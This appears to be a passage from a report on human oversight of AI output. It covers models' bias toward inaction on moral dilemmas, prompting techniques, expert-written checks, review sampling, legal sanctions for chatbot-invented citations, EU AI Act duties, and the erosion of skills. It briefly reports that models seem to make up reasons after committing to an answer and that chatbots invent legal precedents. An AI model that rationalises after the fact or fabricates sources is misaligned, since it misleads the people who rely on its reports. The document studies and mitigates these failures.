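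Eight models answered "no" both ways at rates ranging from 6% of the pairs (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 55% (Gemma 3 12B). Among five other models tested separately, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 18% of the pairs and GLM-4.6 in 25%. Rates in ordinary use are probably lower, because the researchers kept only dilemmas on which AI personas representing different moral theories disagreed. The eight models averaged 30% on those dilemmas and about 17% on a random sample from the full collection.

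The researchers also tested four instructions that might reduce the bias. The table gives averages for the eight models.

| Instruction | "No" both ways | "Yes" both ways | Same outcome both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer yes or no | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
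| Answer, imagine the mirror case, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Asking models for reasoning or a principle before the answer reduced their bias towards inaction, but only about half of the answers that lost this bias became consistent, and the other half became biased towards action. With Llama 3.1 8B, asking for a principle first instead raised the rate of inaction bias from 49% to 90%. The two instructions that did worst on average both had the model commit to an answer before thinking further, and the researchers suspect that it then made up reasons for that answer.

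A reader can therefore ask for the considerations before the verdict, and put the mirror question in a separate chat instead of asking the model to imagine it. Someone deciding about surgery could ask "Should I book the operation?" and then "It's booked for Monday. Should I cancel it?" If the model answers "no" to both, its answers contradict each other and favour neither choice. But the comparison is fair only if nothing else changes. A booked operation may mean that a surgeon has already recommended it, which would be a good reason to keep the appointment. Only a doctor can say whether the two cases match.

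### Asking how informed people divide

In the 60/40 example, asking how opinion divides can reveal the 40% that a verdict hides. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that models describe the spread of a group's opinions more accurately than they reproduce it by simulating the group's members. So a resident can ask how people who have studied banning cars from town centres divide, in roughly what proportions, and why, instead of asking whether the town should adopt a ban.

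*Verbalized Sampling* uses a similar idea to restore variety. A model asked five separate times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time, but it gives five different ones when asked for five jokes with their probabilities. In creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary requests, and it also broadened the range of answers to factual questions with several right answers. It is less certain whether it works as well for moral or political advice.

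Although models describe a group better than they simulate it, the percentages they report can still be wrong, and "informed people" are harder to define than the groups in opinion surveys. Anyone can check a model's figures for the public against a poll, if one exists. But there may be no poll of what "most tax lawyers" think, and then only someone who knows the field can tell whether the description is right. Even a rough description is useful when it conflicts with the model's verdict. If a model flatly recommends a ban and then reports that researchers are evenly split, the conflict shows that its recommendation was too firm.

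### Looking for what is missing

The reader can also ask a fresh chat for the strongest case against the answer, naming the people who hold that view. The results for "argue the opposite" suggest treating the reply as a list of points to consider, not as a correction of the model's verdict. A reader needs no expertise to notice a point that the original answer left out.

It is harder to tell whether the AI has given the strongest opposing case. A weak version can make the original answer look better than it is. A layperson can compare the AI's version with something an advocate of that view has written and see whether the main arguments match. A specialist may notice an argument missing from both.

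An answer's reasons are worth checking even when its verdict seems sensible. Russo and colleagues found that ten values, led by autonomy, care and well-being, made up 82% of those that models mentioned when explaining their judgements, while people's ten most common values made up only 35% of theirs. People raised some concerns, including child welfare, more often than models did. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* also found that models often reached the same judgement as people for different moral reasons. For example, an answer to a parent considering a move abroad for work may recommend the right thing but discuss only the parent's freedom to choose, leaving out the children. Asking who else the decision affects, and what they would say, helps a reader notice such omissions.

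Finally, the reader can compare the answer with the range of expert opinion, which professional guidelines, surveys of experts and research reviews often set out. Suppose one medical society recommends a screening test from the age of 40 and another from 50. A reader who finds both guidelines can see that a chatbot's advice to start at 45 is within that range and that advice never to have the test is outside it. But an answer outside the range may be right if a large trial has appeared since the societies wrote their advice, and an answer inside it may be wrong for a patient whose family history calls for earlier testing. The patient needs a doctor to tell whether either exception applies.

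## How can organisations use experienced judgement without running out of it?

Organisations rarely have enough experienced staff to read everything an AI system produces, so they must choose where to use them. An expert can write the standard for a good answer before the model runs, review a sample of its output, handle the cases that software flags, or sign off the result and take responsibility for it. Each arrangement lets different errors through, and all four depend on people whose skills may fade and who will eventually leave.

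### Writing down what the expert knows

Written criteria let an organisation apply one person's experience to thousands of answers. AFAS, a Dutch software company, tried to go further by turning its support staff's judgement into a procedure a computer could run. A language model drafted replies to customers, and an employee checked each draft before sending it. *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?* (Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi, 2024) draws on about 500 of the staff's decisions to accept or reject a draft, and on a day spent shadowing an employee with 12 years' experience. The researchers then built an automatic check that imitates how the staff decide and uses the company's internal documentation as its source of facts.

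On a small test set of 154 rated answers, the check caught 55% of the very untrue ones but gave 18% of them its top score. It could therefore save staff from reading many bad drafts, but if AFAS sent out every top-scoring draft unread, nearly one in five of the worst answers would reach a customer. Fransen (2026), in *New framework verifies AI-generated chatbot answers*, explains that wrong answers are often easier to spot than right ones, because an answer can look correct and still lack a crucial detail. He reports an estimate that the method could save up to 15,000 working hours a year on yes/no questions and requests for instructions, roughly the work of nine full-time employees.

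A procedure like this also copies the staff's mistakes, because past decisions record what staff accepted, whether or not it was correct. It goes out of date as the product changes, so AFAS still needs people who know the software well enough to correct the documentation.

Gren and Dobslaw (2026), in *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)*, propose bringing in experts before anyone builds the system. The experts decide what it may answer and what a good answer must contain, put the organisation's documents in order, and test the system until it meets their standard, typically in three to five rounds. After launch, they keep spot-checking it and turn every fault they find into a new test. Experts may also set requirements that a programmer would be unlikely to think of. For example, personnel experts might require the system to tell employees to consult a specialist whenever it gives certain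 interpretations of the rules, even accurate ones.

Gren and Dobslaw don't report how many errors their framework prevents. The best support for it comes from the office-work benchmark described earlier, in which an AI judge with written checks was far more reliable than judges without them. Written criteria can't cover a problem that nobody foresaw. Gren and Dobslaw also found it hard to recruit people who know both the subject and how to maintain a set of tests.

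Senior experts sometimes disagreed about what company policy meant, and the framework requires them to resolve those disagreements before launch. That is sensible for a holiday policy, which should have one meaning. But where informed people disagree for good reasons, a single agreed answer would make the system one-sided by design, so the criteria should require it to present both views.

### Two hundred outputs and one specialist

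Suppose one specialist is responsible for 200 AI outputs a day and needs five minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all would take 16 hours and 40 minutes, but she has only five hours, enough to check 60 properly. Suppose also that ten of the 200 are wrong and that she catches 80% of the errors in the outputs she checks properly. The table uses invented but plausible figures to compare four ways she could use the five hours.

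| What she does | Errors caught per day | Errors that get through | What she tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims all 200 for 90 seconds each, catching 30% of errors | 3.0 | 7.0 | Anything she would have to look up |
| Checks 60 at random | 2.4 | 7.6 | Whatever is in the other 140 |
| Checks the 60 that software finds most suspicious, which contain 70% of the errors | 5.6 | 4.4 | Errors that look normal to the software |
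| Checks the 50 most suspicious, which contain 65% of the errors, and 10 of the rest at random | 5.4 | 4.6 | Much the same, but she learns how common they are |

The random sample catches the fewest errors, but it gives a fair estimate of how often the model is wrong. One day's sample is small, though, so even if all 60 outputs are right, the true error rate could still be nearly 5%.

Checking only flagged outputs catches more than twice as many errors, as long as the flags are good. But three wrong outputs a day go unflagged, and because the specialist never checks unflagged outputs, she can't discover that the software is missing them. If she adds ten random checks, she catches about 0.2 fewer errors a day. Over 20 working days, those checks uncover about four errors that the software missed, and she can use them to improve the flags.

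The flags should also depend on how much harm an error would cause. If one kind of output is wrong 10% of the time and each error wastes five minutes, leaving it unchecked wastes an average of half a minute per output. If another kind is wrong only 1% of the time but each error causes 40 hours of work, the average loss is 24 minutes. The specialist should check the second kind first, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

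Sorting by risk has been tested on a large scale in breast screening. A Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews divided 105,934 women into two groups. In one group, software scored the mammograms for risk, then a single radiologist read most scans and two read the riskiest. In the other, two radiologists read every scan, which is the standard procedure. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do in the AI group and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure.

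The researchers then counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the radiologists had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, so the lighter workload did not appear to lead to more missed cancers. The software was an image classifier, and at least one radiologist still read every scan. An office that leaves most of its AI output unread is taking a bigger risk, and it may never learn of the errors it missed.

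Writing criteria takes time the specialist could spend reviewing. Suppose she stops checking flagged outputs for a five-day week and writes criteria that cut the model's errors from ten a day to eight. About 28 errors she would have caught get through that week. When she resumes checking, 3.5 errors get through each day instead of 4.4, so it takes about 32 working days to make up for the 28 she missed. Writing the criteria is therefore worthwhile for a system that will run for years, but not for a project that ends next month.

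### Taking responsibility

Having to sign a document gives someone a reason to check it carefully, and in some work the law requires a signature. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it. A lawyer who cites a chatbot's invented precedent without looking it up has not made that inquiry.

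Courts have punished lawyers for this repeatedly. A Florida lawyer was fined and referred to the state Bar after an appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in his filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. In New York, a federal judge ended a case over false AI citations and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports.

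The EU's AI Act requires organisations to arrange human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

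These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), gives new start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments also weakened a broader duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure their staff's AI literacy, but under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) they should now "take measures to support" it.

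Neither article requires anyone to measure whether the overseer catches errors. Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute for measuring this, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT gave them wrong recommendations. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often assume an organisation chart proves oversight.

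Critics argue that such a reviewer exists mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a system's failure much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If the specialist in the example had to sign all 200 outputs in an hour, she would have 18 seconds for each, which is too little time to check them, and her signature would be on any that were wrong.

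In a Delaware case that comes close to this, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief containing legal authorities that AI had invented. One was local counsel, a lawyer who handles a case in his home area alongside lawyers from elsewhere. He said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports.

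Local counsel needed enough time to check whether the cited cases existed, or the willingness to refuse to file, but not rare expertise. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to reviewers who lack the time or sources to check something, or the authority to reject it. Making reviewers responsible is fair when they have all three, though it can still make them too cautious, like the radiologists who said they would order a follow-up for anything the software marked.

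An organisation can test whether its reviewers actually catch errors by planting known errors in the work they review and counting how many they find. If they find 80% of 50 planted errors, that estimate of their catch rate is accurate to within about 11 percentage points. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, and someone must remove any that the reviewers miss.

### Skills that fade or never form

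The best-known evidence that AI can erode skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and software can mark possible ones on the screen. Sánchez reports a 2025 study in which doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine at their clinics. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, a drop of about a fifth.

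It was a single before-and-after comparison, so the patients or the working conditions may also have changed. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a warning sign that needs further study. Patients may still benefit overall, since AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% in a separate randomised trial. The loss matters when the software is unavailable, and probably also when it misses something, because the doctor must then rely on their own skill.

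Regular practice without AI might preserve doctors' unaided skill, but it would lower detection for patients who hadn't volunteered for it. If AI adds 14.4 percentage points to the detection rate, turning it off for one procedure in ten lowers the average by about 1.4 points. Practising on recorded procedures with known results would be safer, and would also show the clinic whether its doctors' unaided skill is falling.

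Beginners, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. In early 2026 the Anthropic researchers Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an experiment in which 52 programmers, most of them junior, learned to use an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an AI assistant. That half averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

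The quiz came straight after one short session, so it can't measure the effects of using AI for months. The results also give some support to the idea that AI can teach, because participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

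Employers could also teach checking directly. In the experiment with hidden coding defects, participants fixed far more defects after seeing their first-round results. A trainee could judge each of a set of AI answers with known faults, then see what they had missed. Someone experienced would have to choose and explain the faults, but could reuse the exercise with every new group.

### Where the next reviewers come from

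Many experts learned to judge work by first doing the simpler parts of it, and AI now does many of those parts. Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026), in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, argue that junior jobs used to both get work done and train the next generation of experts. They give the example of a student whose AI-written vaccination plan is logical but ignores unreliable refrigeration and electricity. Someone who had worked under those conditions would probably notice the omission.

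Managers have similar worries. In Human Resources Director's *Entry-level roles and AI* (2026), Sarah Novelli, a personnel executive, recalls that as a beginner she looked up what she didn't know in employment law or the contract. She can now tell from experience when ChatGPT's answer is wrong, but new staff don't have that experience yet. These are opinions, and neither article measures whether today's juniors have worse judgement.

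The evidence about jobs is firmer. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied US payroll records. They found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of more experienced workers in the most exposed occupations had held steady or grown. Payroll records can't prove that AI was the cause, and the technology industry was also cutting back for other reasons at the time.

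An organisation that hires fewer juniors may not notice the effect on its supply of experts for years. Suppose a firm has 40 specialists and loses 10% of them a year, training takes six years, and half the trainees stay. To replace the four specialists it loses each year, it must hire eight trainees a year. If it hires four instead, it saves money and still gets four new specialists a year for the next six years, from trainees it has already hired. After that it gets two a year. Five years later it has about 32 specialists, and the number keeps falling towards 20. If a manager waits for the shortage before hiring more trainees, they will take another six years to qualify.

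Experienced people may also be leaving work sooner. Sanzenbacher (2026), in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, used US survey data to see whether employed people aged 55 and over were still working a year later. Before ChatGPT's launch, those in occupations whose tasks AI can do well were less likely than others to have stopped working, after adjusting for differences such as education and pay. Since then, that difference has nearly disappeared.

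Sanzenbacher estimates that the change linked to AI exposure raised older computer programmers' yearly chance of stopping work from 8.7% to 11.1%. If those rates held for five years and nobody returned, 56 out of 100 would still be working, compared with 63 at the lower rate. For painters, whose work AI can hardly do, the chance rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%.

Much of the overall increase was in unemployment, with almost none in retirement. The newly unemployed were still looking for work, so employers who need reviewers could hire some of them. The study measured what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a worker's employer used it. Sanzenbacher also warns that cuts to government research funding may have exaggerated the result.

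These departures reduce the supply of reviewers only if the people leaving know things that their replacements don't. None of the studies of error-catching described earlier shows that workers catch more errors because they are older. The very experienced radiologists presumably did better on wrong suggestions because of what they had learned about mammograms, and a 60-year-old who took up radiology last year would not have that advantage. Huxiu's *人工智能正在改变年长员工的职业轨迹* (2026), a Chinese essay on AI and older employees' careers, suggests that a 55-year-old engineer may understand AI output better than a 25-year-old newcomer. The essay credits decades of professional knowledge, which is expertise rather than age. Its claim is plausible, but it offers no data.

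AI could also keep experienced people at work longer. Sanzenbacher cites research suggesting that personal computers lengthened the careers of older workers who were comfortable with them. Other work, however, suggests that pressure to adopt computers pushed some people into early retirement. The Pension Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers* finds that, even after accounting for education, older Americans more often hold jobs in which AI can do many of the tasks but experience and judgement remain essential.

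Employers can influence the outcome. The Huxiu essay describes a vicious circle in which a company assumes that older staff can't learn AI tools, trains only younger staff, and then treats the older group's lack of skill as proof that it was right. The essay recommends pairing older and younger staff, so that the younger teach the tools and the older teach the business. The pairs could review AI answers together, with the junior giving a verdict first and the senior then explaining what they would have checked. This would take some of the specialist's five hours a day, but it would also help train her replacement.
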